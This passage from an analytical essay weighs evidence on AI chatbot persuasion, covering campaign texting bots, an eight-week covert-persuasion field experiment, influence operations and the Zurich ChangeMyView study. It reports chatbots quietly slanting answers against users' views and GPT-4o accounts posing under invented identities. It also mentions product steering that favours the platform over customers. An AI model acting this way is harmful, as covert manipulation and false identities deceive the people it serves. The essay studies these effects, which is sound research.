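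The best field evidence comes from political campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the US midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, decided to use them despite being "personally pretty against AI". Such chatbots work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

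But few voters reply. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and only 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters contacted. Similarly, *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (Huxiu 虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to talk to an AI about politics.

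These response rates are strong evidence that the petition and donation experiments overstate what a chatbot would achieve across everyone a campaign contacts. The chatbots may still have persuaded those who replied. Also, an hour of texting may involve only a few messages.

Texts cost so little that a low response rate doesn't make the method a poor investment. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises a study in which researchers estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. According to Simon, the estimate includes the cost of reaching people. But it relies on survey experiments, and the researchers also found that traditional methods currently work better on a large scale. A campaign might therefore persuade its first voters cheaply with a chatbot but soon run out of people willing to talk to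 it.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued on the quiet

A chatbot that people already use has their attention, so it could try to persuade them by slanting its answers when they bring up a subject. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

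| Treatment | Change in attitude | Change on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36, about ten times the 0.034 effect of eight weeks of quiet persuasion. With roughly a thousand people in each group, the smaller effect could well be due to chance, but the experiment was large enough to rule out a quiet effect anywhere near 0.36. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

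This is the most direct test of Simon's and Tadepalli's claims, and it supports them. The effect may be so small because people resisted the quiet arguments, or because they hardly ever discussed economic policy with the chatbot. If they hardly ever discussed it, the chatbot might have much more influence on a subject that people ask about every day. The average is still the right figure for judging how such a chatbot would affect public opinion on that policy, since it includes everyone who never raised the subject.

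A small average effect could also matter if one company's chatbot had enough users. One percentage point of 100 million users is a million people. Huxiu similarly says that small effects could give a platform great power if AI became the single gateway to search, shopping and political information, but adds that people have often overestimated the influence of new media.

### What elections and fake accounts can show

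Tadepalli also looks for evidence of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. The Republicans lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, the Republicans should have done better than their polls.

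This is weak evidence. The experiments found large effects from conversations, whereas the Republicans used AI to make advertisements. Nobody knows how they would have done without the advertisements, and the polls would already have included anyone who had changed their mind by the time of the survey.

A realistic effect of the chatbots would also be undetectable in election results. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as Kalla's open one, a very generous assumption, about 3,600 people would change their position. That is less than 0.4% of the voters contacted, far too few to detect when the polling error is four points, though enough that it could decide a very close race.

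Tadepalli's other examples come from covert campaigns. OpenAI's first report on the subject described five foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation had spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recently, an investigation found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

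These cases fit the claim that attention is scarce, since an unknown account has no audience. But the first report dates from 2024, and OpenAI can only describe the operations it catches. An operation that replies to its own posts is probably easier to catch than one that blends in. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the fake accounts.

### People who invite persuasion

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment on Reddit. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o write comments on ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without telling users about the experiment. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, where contractors rated arguments written for the same kind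 of discussion, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. The model therefore seems to have done better with real users than in the laboratory, the opposite of what Tadepalli would predict.

The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because the contractors judged how good an argument looked, while the Reddit users decided whether it had changed their own minds. The AI accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These invented experiences may have persuaded people who would have ignored the same argument from a labelled chatbot. Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks the lies make it more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others would lie too.

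The experiment also avoided the problem of getting people's attention, because people on ChangeMyView have asked for counter-arguments and promised to consider them. Almost nobody who receives a campaign text has done that. The result is compatible with Simon's view that AI can be very persuasive outside the laboratory when people want to listen, but has little influence when they don't.

Although AI has beaten experts in experiments, Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion, since Linch includes building relationships and attracting attention. The canvassers in the donation experiment, for example, never had to attract a passer-by's attention.

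A shopping assistant often doesn't have to get customers' attention, because they come to it with a question, as everyone in the platform's chatbot trial did. The low response rates to political texts are therefore a poor guide to what a shopping assistant could do. The trial compared having a chatbot with having none, so it didn't measure how far the chatbot could steer customers towards a product that suited the platform better than it suited them. A shop could test such steering by randomly choosing which product its assistant favours, then tracking purchases, returns and whether customers come back.
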